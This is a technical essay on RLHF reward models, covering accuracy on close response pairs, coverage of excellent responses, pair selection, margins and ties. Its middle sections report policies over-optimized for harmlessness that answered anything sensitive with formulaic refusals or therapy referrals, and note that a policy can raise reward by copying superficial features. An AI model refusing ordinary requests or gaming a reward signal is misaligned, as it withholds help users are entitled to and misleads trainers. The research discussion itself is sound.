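A large quality gap between two responses improves a reward model's accuracy only if the model has learned to recognize that kind of quality. The safety model was right on just 64.6% of the helpfulness pairs in which annotators considered one response significantly better.

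People also find close pairs harder. Touvron and colleagues state that annotators agreed more often when the responses were clearly different, though they don't give an agreement rate for each level in the table. When they compared finished chat models, they had three people judge each pair and measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, toward the lower end when the two models had similar win rates, as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT did, and toward the higher end when one was clearly better.

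As Meta's models improved over 14 weekly batches, annotators marked a sharply higher share of pairs as negligibly different or unsure, and a lower share as significantly different. Such a shift lowers overall accuracy even if the reward model stays the same. The helpfulness model would be right 66% of the time if each rating had the same number of pairs, but 62% of the time if the shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the most distinct pairs to the closest. Annotators also moved from simple prompts to more complex ones during the project, so better responses may not be the only reason for the shift.

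The effect is much smaller in Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The paper reports accuracy on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and on a subset of those votes where the responses were similar. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model, scored 66.6% overall and 65.8% on the subset. The largest drop for any reward model was two percentage points, and Starling-RM-34B did slightly better on the subset.

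This small difference does not contradict Meta's results. Two responses can look similar and still differ greatly in quality, for instance if one makes a mistake in a calculation. The benchmark's accuracy also excludes tied votes, which removes many of the pairs that users found hardest to separate. Length still helped to predict the votes on similar responses, since a baseline that favors longer answers scored 61.3% on them, more than several trained reward models did.

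Laboratory measurements avoid disagreement between human judges. In *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of two molecules had the higher value of some property, such as solubility or activity at a dopamine receptor. They grouped the pairs by the difference between the measured values, relative to the spread in the dataset. Claude was near chance on the closest pairs and right about 65% to 66% of the time on the pairs furthest apart. Judging molecules is very different from judging chatbot responses, but the result shows that a recent model can have trouble with close pairs even when the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion.

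Wijaya and colleagues also simulated rankers with different patterns of error and used them to search for promising molecules. The search worked better when the mistakes fell mainly on close pairs, meaning molecules of nearly equal quality, than when they were spread evenly or tied to particular chemical structures. Picking the wrong molecule from a close pair makes little difference to the quality of the one chosen. A drop in accuracy caused by close pairs may therefore do less harm than its size suggests.

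Close comparisons can also lower accuracy at the bottom of the range, as the table of simulated tenths implies. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a model that predicts rewards for robots from camera images puts consecutive moments of a robot's attempt in the right order. Results differed greatly between expert and random attempts, although the training data included both. The paper notes that rewards stay low during random attempts, so the correct order depends on much smaller differences. The model's accuracy was above 80% for reward differences between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalized scale but fell for larger ones, possibly because the expert robots began to move at random once they had finished the task.

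*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* finds that automatic methods for ranking whole language models also do worse when the models perform similarly.

### Comparing good and bad pairs at the same gap

To test whether reward models really are worse at ranking good responses, researchers would need to compare pairs of good responses with pairs of bad ones that have the same true gap in reward and equally reliable labels. They could show many pairs to a large panel of careful judges and keep those where about 75% of the panel preferred the same response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that split corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 anywhere on the scale. A reward model with uniform error would choose the panel's favorite equally often among good pairs and bad pairs. If a model chose the favorite less often among the good pairs, neither restriction of range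 nor noisier labels could explain the difference.

The researchers would need separate quality ratings to decide which pairs were good and which were bad, because sorting by the reward model's own scores would reintroduce regression to the mean. Both groups should cover the same prompts, since good responses may come disproportionately from easy ones. About 1,400 pairs in each group, far more than the small MT-Bench sets contain, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%.

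Meta's safety data come fairly close to this design. Annotators marked whether each response was safe, and Touvron and colleagues report the safety model's accuracy separately for each combination:

| Pair | Share of safety data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response preferred to unsafe one | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both responses safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both responses unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

The model had most of its difficulty comparing responses of the same kind, whether both were safe or both were unsafe. The first two rows also fit the idea that reward models can spot bad behavior but struggle to rank good behavior, but the last row shows that the model was almost as poor at ranking two unsafe responses as two safe ones.

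A difference of three points remains, but slightly smaller gaps between the safe responses could account for all of it. A perfect scorer would match 56.9% of labels if every gap were 0.28 and 59.9% if every gap were 0.40. The training data may also have contributed, because choosing between two safe responses may depend largely on helpfulness, which was not the main focus of the safety model's training. Meta found that including 10% helpfulness data in that training was especially useful for pairs where both responses were safe.

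Preference Proxy Evaluations provides another partial test, using questions whose answers a program can check. Each comparison is between a right and a wrong answer from the same language model, so human disagreement does not affect the results. All 13 trained reward models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from GPT-4o-mini than when they came from Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3-8B, which are generally weaker. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reward models averaged 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 for each of the other two.

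This apparent loss of accuracy on a stronger model's output may come from the questions, which differed between models. For each language model, the benchmark mostly keeps questions that the model answers correctly 10% to 90% of the time, so a stronger model's questions are likely to be harder. The reward models also averaged only 0.58 on answers by Claude 3 Haiku, so their accuracy did not consistently fall as the answering model got stronger. The benchmark tested only whether they could separate right answers from wrong ones, not whether they could rank several right ones.

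The graded search passages in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* allow a direct comparison between the top of a quality scale (best–acceptable pairs) and the bottom (acceptable–unacceptable pairs). This would come close to the test described above, but the gap in quality may not be the same size in both. The judges also had trouble with wide gaps. When the order of the passages was reversed, they contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the best–unacceptable pairs, which the study counts as ties.

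The rubric experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not match the gaps either. Researchers could make a better comparison with Anthropic's existing labels by grouping the pairs by both the gap between the two scores and the level of the scores. If pairs with a predicted gap of 1 showed the expected 73% agreement at low scores but only 65% at high scores, the closeness of the predicted scores could not explain the drop. Researchers would still need repeated labels to find out whether the reward model had become less accurate or the crowdworkers less consistent.

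## Why do the training data contain so few excellent responses?

Close pairs and noisy scores can account for much of the published drop in accuracy. Bai and colleagues also blamed a shortage of training data at high scores. Some shortage is hard to avoid, because a reward model has to exist before the policy it will train. Developers collect comparisons of responses from the models they already have, which are usually weaker than the one they hope to produce. Responses as good as the later policy's best ones get into the data only when a weaker model happens to write them. This is a problem of coverage, or how well the training data represent the responses the reward model will later score.

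### How rare the best responses are

An excellent response here means one that is better than 99% of the base policy's responses to the same prompt. If a developer draws N responses, the probability that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 2% for a pair, 15% for 16 responses and 63% for 100. A reward model can learn directly how excellent responses compare with each other only from pairs in which both are excellent, which make up one in 10,000 random pairs. Anthropic's first set of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons would contain four or five such pairs if every response were an independent draw from one model.

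Best-of-N sampling considerably raises the number of pairs in which both replies are excellent. If every reply were the best of 16, about 2.2% of pairs would qualify, or about 1,100 in a set of 52,000. This assumes a perfect selector, which would pick an excellent reply about 15% of the time. A selector as noisy as the scorer simulated earlier would pick one about 9% of the time, which leaves a little over 400 pairs.

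If one in 100 of the base policy's responses is excellent, a policy that gave only those responses, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the base policy. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. In Anthropic's training runs the divergence was typically below 100, and a divergence of 20 is enough to confine a policy to one in 500 million of the base policy's responses. Much of the change may be in style rather than quality, but the policy can clearly reach responses that no practical sample from the base policy would include.

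### Anthropic's three sets of comparisons

Bai and colleagues tried to get more excellent responses by collecting comparisons from better and better policies. The first set came from a language model trained to act as if its prompt contained examples of good conversations, the second from best-of-N sampling, and the third from the weekly policies. The final reward model scored a much larger share of replies at the top of the range in the later two sets than in the first. The chart of these scores doesn't show how many high-scoring replies each set contained, and the third set supplied just under a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons.

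The increase in replies with high predicted reward may overstate the increase in excellent replies, because Anthropic had trained the weekly policies against earlier versions of the model that scored them. Human judgments provide better evidence that the new data helped. The team trained one policy on comparisons from the first set only and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three sets, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. The source of the comparisons therefore mattered as well as their number, although the mixed data were also more varied, which may explain some of the preference.

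### Data that taught only what to avoid

Anthropic's harmlessness data had a more serious gap. After the first turn of a conversation, they gave almost no indication of how an assistant could respond well to a harmful request. Each red-teaming conversation continued from the reply that the crowdworker had picked as more harmful, so that workers could fully explore the model's weaknesses. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, whereas the helpfulness conversations improved. During training, the reply that the worker had not picked counted as the better one, but it was often only the less harmful of two bad replies.

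Many of the policies trained on these data gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. To investigate, Bai and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter policy and tracked its scores on held-out helpfulness and red-teaming prompts. The scores stayed well within the range of the comparison data on helpfulness prompts, but on red-teaming prompts they rose into the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where there were few examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized the policy for harmlessness while probably under-optimizing it for helpfulness.

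A policy could easily get a high harmlessness score by recognizing harmful requests and answering them with a harmless reply such as "I can't answer that." The reward model could tell harmful replies from harmless ones, but its data did little to teach it to score a thoughtful refusal above a formulaic one. This is close to the suspected pattern, in which reward models detect bad behavior well but rank good behavior poorly.

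More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have fixed this, because workers who judge only harmlessness have little reason to prefer another reply to a flat refusal. The team wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". To teach that, they planned to ask workers to choose the best reply instead of the most harmful one. In early trials, some workers had been confused by having to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harm, and had made labeling errors. In the meantime, the team partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which made the policy less cautious but did not teach the reward model what a good refusal looks like.

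### Using responses from stronger models

A stronger model can supply the excellent responses that the base policy rarely produces. These responses are off-policy, meaning they come from a source other than the policy being trained. Much public data is already off-policy. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), responses in open datasets typically come from outdated or mismatched models, and training on them can worsen results.

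The reward model may learn to recognize a response's source instead of its quality. Suppose a developer pairs each of the base policy's responses with one from a much stronger model. The stronger model wins nearly every time, so any feature that distinguishes the two models' responses, such as headings or a common opening phrase, predicts the label almost as well as quality does. A policy could then raise its score by copying the headings.

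Zhang and colleagues tested off-policy data on medical questions. For each of 5,000 prompts, they generated one pair of responses with Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy they planned to train, and another pair with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 picked the better response in each pair. They trained reward models on these choices and then used each reward model to train the policy. They measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, and how the policy scored on HealthBench, a medical test graded with expert-curated rubrics.

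| Source of the reward model's training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (policy before training) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The Gemini pairs helped, but less than pairs from the policy did. Adding them to the policy's pairs raised the win rate without changing the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned superficial features from the Gemini responses that a language model judge rates highly. The combined result fits this explanation, since GPT-4.1 both labeled the training pairs and judged the final answers. However, the combined reward model was also trained on twice as many pairs, and the choice of 1,000 test prompts alone gives each win rate a margin of error of about three percentage points.

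Gemini's style is less likely to explain the poor result from Gemini pairs alone. Both responses in each pair came from Gemini, so features common to all its writing could not predict which one GPT-4.1 would prefer. The reward model may have lacked examples of the mistakes that Qwen3-8B-Base makes. A dataset of only excellent responses would also leave out the much worse ones that the policy writes at the start of training.

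Reward models trained on a stronger model's responses can still improve weaker policies. Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models, yet policies less than a fiftieth of that size improved when trained against the resulting reward models. Some of the smaller policies were unstable in training, and Bai and colleagues attributed this to the reward models having been trained on little text like the text these policies produced.

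Off-policy data can also work well on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and trained eight reward models on the best 26 million, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. At its release, their 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they tried.

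The new model was also much less sensitive to style. In the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The team's previous reward model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 49.3% of these pairs, while the new one was right on 86.5%. Because the data have so many sources, the style of any one source is probably a poor guide to which response is better.

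Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to their small initial dataset gave no improvement. A preliminary 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 carefully selected comparisons beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People checked some of the labels using search engines and other tools, and language models labeled many more, guided by similar human-checked examples. In a separate test, human checking with tools raised the average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 when people saw only the conversation and the two responses.

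Zhang and colleagues accept that off-policy comparisons can work in large numbers, but note that specialized fields such as healthcare may not have enough of them. Even the preliminary run used 290,000 comparisons, 58 times as many as the 5,000 Gemini pairs. It is also unclear how much the Skywork data improved the ranking of excellent responses, because the benchmark averages combine pairs of every quality. In the large automatic stage, the Skywork team selected comparisons partly by whether existing reward models agreed with the label. This removes many wrong labels, but it may also remove correct labels on pairs of excellent responses that those models can't yet rank.

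### The coverage coefficient

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often a response appears in the data with how often the policy produces it. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the source of the data gives response y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the same probability for the policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the largest ratio between the two:

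C = max over x and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x).

In the sky example with five responses, the base policy gave each response 20% of the time and the strongly optimized policy gave D 86% of the time, so C is 86/20 = 4.3. For a policy that gives only the top 1% of the base policy's responses, C is at least 100. If the policy gives a response that could never appear in the data, C is infinite.

The reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses is at most C times its average squared error on the data. With an error of 0.1 on the data and a C of 100, the bound is 10, which is too loose to be of much use. The actual error reaches the bound only if the reward model's mistakes are all on responses that the policy has made much more common. That would be unlikely if the policy changed at random, but optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates.

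C can be large even when the KL divergence is limited, because the divergence is an average and C depends on the single largest ratio. With a divergence of only 5, a policy could produce one response half the time even if that response was more than 20,000 times rarer under the base policy. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C is reasonably small for every policy within the KL limit to guarantee good results from RLHF.

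*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves how coverage limits what a policy can learn from a fixed set of comparisons. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. A greedy policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. A pessimistic policy instead uses the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, which penalizes responses unlike those that labelers compared.

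The pessimistic policy falls short of the best possible policy by an amount at most proportional to √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's features. The same guarantee holds for any other target policy that the data cover, but it is weak for targets they cover badly. The greedy policy can do much worse, because a response that labelers have hardly ever compared can get a high estimate by luck, and the greedy policy will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses where the greedy policy's average shortfall is at least 0.1 however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

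*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) says the difference arises because the pessimistic guarantee needs the data to cover only the best policy, while the greedy one needs them to cover every policy that the learner might mistake for the best. Pessimism is difficult to implement with neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty has a partly similar effect because it keeps the policy near the data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for a greedy method without explicit pessimism, though these guarantees also depend on a coverage coefficient.

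If the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, more comparisons from the same source reduce the error only up to a point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited data, such a model learns the best fit for the base policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's. In a two-dimensional example with a very small network, the reward model was accurate near the starting policy but grew less accurate as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose and then fell.

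Even when the reward model has the right form, learning it takes more comparisons if coverage is poor. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any method restricted to comparisons of the base policy's responses, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in the worst case in proportion to the coverage coefficient. In the paper's analysis, collecting fresh comparisons from each updated policy avoids much of this increase.

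Kim and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, define coverage by the features of responses. Data can cover these features much better than they cover the responses themselves. Suppose the data compare accurate but muddled answers, and clear but inaccurate ones, with answers that are neither accurate nor clear. A reward model that adds up the value of accuracy and clarity can then give its highest score to an answer that is both, even though the data contain no such answer. The rarity of excellent responses is therefore less of a problem when they combine qualities that the data cover separately than when they depend on something the data hardly contain, such as talking a user out of a harmful request.

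## How does the choice of pairs to compare affect what the model learns?

A reward model can train on many excellent responses and still learn little about how to rank them against each other. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the score gap within a pair, so if every excellent response is paired with a poor one, the model learns little more than that excellent responses beat poor ones. Random pairing has much the same effect, and developers often strengthen this effect by discarding pairs whose responses are close in quality. Most experiments find that discarding these pairs improves results, but few test how well the reward model ranks excellent responses.

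### What random pairs contain

Suppose a developer draws 44,000 random pairs of responses from one policy, as many as in Anthropic's first set of helpfulness comparisons. The table below shows the expected number of each kind of pair when responses are sorted by true reward. Some pairs count in more than one row.

| Pair | Expected number |
|---|---|
| One response from the bottom tenth, one from above it | 7,920 |
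| One response from the top tenth, one from below it | 7,920 |
| Both from the bottom tenth | 440 |
| Both from the top tenth | 440 |
| One from the top hundredth, one from the rest of the top tenth | 79 |
| Both from the top hundredth | 4 |

The bottom tenth has as few internal pairs as the top tenth, so the model learns no more about ranking two terrible responses than about ranking two very good ones. Developers rarely notice the gap at the bottom because they seldom need to know which of two terrible responses is worse. A reward model can spot a bad response just by placing it below the others, which it learns to do from 7,920 pairs. It learns to recognize the top tenth from another 7,920 pairs, but very few pairs show how responses within the top tenth differ.

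But the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. Nearly half of Meta's safety comparisons were between two safe responses, yet the safety model was right on only 56.9% of them.

### How much one comparison reveals

Statisticians measure how much a comparison reveals about a score gap by its Fisher information. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. It is 0.25 when labelers split evenly and approaches zero when they all agree. If n labelers compare the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is

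standard error = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

A developer can be reasonably sure which response is better if the gap d is at least two standard errors from zero, which takes about 4 / (d² × p(1 − p)) comparisons. Measuring the size of the gap to within 0.5 in either direction takes about 16 / (p(1 − p)) comparisons.

| True gap | Preference rate | Comparisons to establish the order | Comparisons to measure the gap to within 0.5 |
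|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 404 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68 | 68 |
| 1 | 73% | 20 | 81 |
| 2 | 88% | 10 | 152 |

A few dozen comparisons are enough to show that two responses are close in reward, but showing which of them is better takes hundreds. When the rewards are far apart, a few comparisons are enough to identify the better response, but measuring the size of the gap takes many more. Measuring a gap of 4 to within 0.5 would take about 900 comparisons.

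In the earlier simulation with normally distributed true rewards, two responses from the top tenth differed by 0.43 on average. It takes about 90 comparisons to reliably order two responses that close together, so 440 comparisons would be enough for only about five pairs. A response from the bottom tenth differs from one in the other nine tenths by about 1.95 on average, and ordering two responses that far apart takes about ten comparisons. The 7,920 comparisons between these two groups would therefore be enough for about 800 pairs.

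### Features that recur across prompts

Developers usually collect one label per pair rather than 90, so the network has to combine evidence from different prompts. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, analyze this by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features taken from the last layer of the network before the score. If two responses differ by z in some feature, comparing them gives information z² × p(1 − p) about that feature's weight. The 404 comparisons needed to detect a difference worth 0.2 can then come from 404 different prompts.

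Many faults, such as insults, text that breaks off halfway and refusals of harmless requests, look much the same whatever the user asked. If such a fault lowers a response's reward by 2 points, a reward model can learn that it is bad from about ten pairs in which one response has it. The qualities that make a response excellent are often specific to the prompt, such as an apt analogy for why the sky is blue, or the recognition that a user's question rests on a mistake. Learning that an analogy is apt for one question doesn't help a reward model recognize an apt analogy for another, unless the network has a more general feature for aptness.

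This is a plausible argument, not a measured result, and it has exceptions in both directions. Clarity and brevity separate good responses from excellent ones on almost every prompt. Some errors are also specific to one prompt, such as a wrong number of presidential electors, which Anthropic's reward models missed badly. Whether a feature recurs across prompts may therefore explain a reward model's mistakes better than whether the response is good or bad.

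The model also learns little about what makes a response excellent when that response is paired with a terrible one, because the terrible one's faults already explain the result. When the two responses' rewards differ by 4, a comparison provides a fourteenth as much information about any feature as it would if they were otherwise equal. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player's ability.

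Pairs of nearly identical responses aren't informative either, because z is close to zero. If the responses differ in only one feature, the pair gives the most information about that feature's weight when the reward gap is about 2.4, where 92% of labelers prefer the same response. Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward and varied differences in features. But if a moderate gap is caused by rudeness, the model still learns nothing about analogies from that pair. To learn about analogies, it needs pairs that differ in their analogies and in little else that matters, and these are usually pairs of good responses.

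### Easy pairs teach the order but not the gap

A reward model trained with the logistic loss soon learns almost nothing more from easy pairs. The loss's gradient is 0.12 at a gap of 2 between the two predicted rewards, 0.018 at 4, and 0.0025 at 6. By then the model ranks the pair correctly, but the loss barely changes the gap any further. If every labeler prefers the same response, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. But widening the gap from 4 to 8 lowers the loss by only 0.018. The final gap depends largely on how long training lasts and on what the model learns from other pairs.

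*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best reward model the team trained at Nvidia gave RewardBench responses scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.65. Offsets between prompts probably account for some of this range, and a final step in which the team extrapolated the network's weights may also contribute. Still, if two responses to the same prompt differed by 30, the formula would imply that only one labeler in ten trillion would prefer the lower-scored one, which no dataset could confirm.

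*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, even if the gaps between their rewards are wrong. That is true for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the top-scoring response however small its lead. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps, because it multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β). An error in the gap between a good response and a terrible one does little harm, since the terrible one becomes rare either way, but an error of the same size between two good responses can change which one the policy produces more often.

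Close pairs keep a gradient near 0.5, but their labels split almost evenly, so most of the updates from these pairs cancel out. The network can learn about close differences only from the small remainder. With only one label per pair, a large network can also memorize which response happened to win.

### Discarding close pairs and adding margins

The simplest way to handle noisy labels is to drop them, as Anthropic did with its weakest preferences. For most pairs, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five annotators judge whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The team did not let annotators call two valid responses equally good, because it wanted them to look harder for differences. It then excluded the 22% of pairs where the average preference rounded to zero.

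Meta used the strength of the preference in the loss. Its Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(d − m))).

In the larger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for pairs that annotators rated significantly different and 0 for those they found negligibly different. A pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 2 has a gradient of 0.73, compared with 0.12 without the margin, so the network keeps learning from it. This margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on significantly different pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it on negligibly different pairs from 54.5% to 54.3%. It also pushed the scores toward two extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew, though the team still filtered out pairs with similar responses.

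*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the margin with another way to use preference strength, which is to multiply each pair's loss by its strength, from 1 to 3. This has the same effect as repeating the stronger pairs in the data.

| Loss | RewardBench overall | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| With a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |

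Giving more weight to clear preferences therefore helped even on Chat Hard, where the differences are subtler. But the gain there was about 15 of 456 pairs, and most of Chat Hard tests whether a model can spot a disguised bad answer rather than rank two good ones.

A similar weighting helps when developers train a policy directly on comparisons rather than through a reward model, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, multiplied each pair's DPO loss by a power of the score gap that a reward model assigned to it. On Anthropic's comparisons, the average score given by a separate reward model rose from −1.068 to −1.010 with ordinary DPO and to −0.961 with the weighting.

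### Keeping only pairs with large differences

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's public data and used it to score both responses in every training pair. They call the gap between the two scores the preference difference. They discarded up to 60% of the pairs, keeping those with the largest gaps, then trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs and used it to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the ones that labelers had chosen in the test data. The percentages in parentheses are the shares of pairs kept.

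| Policy | Win rate with all pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Each subset figure is the best result from several subset sizes, which gives the subsets an advantage over the single result with all the data. But the random subsets had the same advantage and gained much less. The best share to keep was usually 50% to 60%. Results tended to get worse with stricter filtering, and Lin and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model learned an oversimplified preference.

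Noisy labels probably account for much of the gain. GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. A reward model trained only on the pairs with the smallest gaps was less than 50% accurate.

However, filtering did not make the reward models noticeably more accurate on the test set. It raised the average probability they gave to the labelers' choices, which suggests larger score gaps. Unless the team rescaled the rewards, larger gaps have the same effect as a smaller KL penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from stronger optimization. The experiment also compared the policies' responses with fairly old ones, which a policy can often beat just by avoiding obvious faults. It therefore shows that large-gap pairs are good for training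 policies of this quality, but not that they teach a reward model to rank excellent responses.

### The case for close comparisons

Comparing responses of similar quality provides information that coarser labels miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness before comparing the two. They consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Zhang and colleagues likewise use pairs of strong responses to refine their rubrics.

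Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a theoretical case for close pairs. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which pairs people should label next. Many such algorithms choose the pair whose gap is most uncertain, but a wide confidence interval doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the order is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the largest value of

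remaining uncertainty = half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|.

This directs labels to close pairs until their order is clear. In one example, each of k pairs depends on a separate feature. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Up to logarithmic factors, an algorithm that chooses pairs only by uncertainty needs a number of labels proportional to k/ε², while the paper's algorithm needs a number proportional to k + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.2, those expressions come to 2,500 and 125.

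Zhao and Jun want the reward model to order every pair correctly, noting that a model can identify the best of three responses and still confuse the other two. Under this goal, misordering two responses with nearly equal rewards counts as much as misordering two with very different rewards, even though the first mistake loses much less true reward. Their proof assumes that the features are known and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In their experiments, the method needed fewer labels than existing ones, including for best-of-N sampling, but they do not establish how such gains affect the trained policy.

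Other experiments are less favorable to close pairs. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, using an existing reward model in place of human labelers. They tested how well the resulting reward models ranked 500 responses to each prompt and how good the top-ranked response was. Their preferred method, which balances varied features against uncertain outcomes, did better than choosing the closest pairs or the pairs with the largest predicted gaps.

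*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared selection methods that often pair two strong responses against methods that look for a large difference between the two responses. For each prompt, 30 open language models wrote responses, a selection method picked two, and another language model judged them. The team trained a reward model on the resulting data and separately trained a policy with DPO. The table gives gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

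| Selection method | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Often two strong responses (DTS) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Often two strong responses (MaxMinLCB) | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

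Pairs of strong responses did worse than random pairs on both measures, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the lack of clear quality differences. The scoring method may also have contributed. The judge rated each response separately from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average won. Since judges' ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale, the labels for these pairs may have been close to random. RewardBench 2 scores also don't separately measure how well a model ranks excellent responses, where such pairs should help most.

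The last row shows that a large difference is not enough. Always pairing the same two Qwen models produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

Selecting pairs carefully may not help much when the candidates are already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a method that selects for policy uncertainty and then filters by reward gap, using DPO on fresh responses from the policy. The method had trouble beating random selection with the same number of labels.

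Unreliable labels may explain why the theory and these experiments disagree. Close pairs are useful if the labels reliably show which response is better, and one quick judgment seldom does. For some Llama 3 prompts, Meta had annotators edit the response they had chosen to improve it further, then trained the reward model to rank the edited version above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Editing produces two good responses that differ in a few specific ways, and the label is more reliable than a choice between two independent responses of similar quality.

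### Learning from ties

Developers can also let labelers mark two responses as equal. The Bradley–Terry model with ties adds a parameter θ, which is at least 1:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θ × e^(−d)).

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probability that A wins and the probability that B wins. There are no ties when θ is 1. When θ is 5, labelers call two equally good responses a tie two-thirds of the time.

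*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that forcing labelers to choose shrinks the learned reward gaps between responses if labelers pick at random when they would rather call a tie. With the tie parameter θ set to 5, a true gap of 0.2 shrinks by 44%, to 0.11, while a gap of 4 shrinks by 23%, to 3.08. The ranking of responses stays the same, and the smaller gaps match the forced choices exactly, so a calibration test against those choices would not detect the shrinkage. But small gaps, including those between good and excellent responses, shrink most in proportion, which weakens a policy's incentive to improve on a good response. In the paper's experiments, training with ties gave better results than the ordinary loss, although the tie labels came from language models rather than people.

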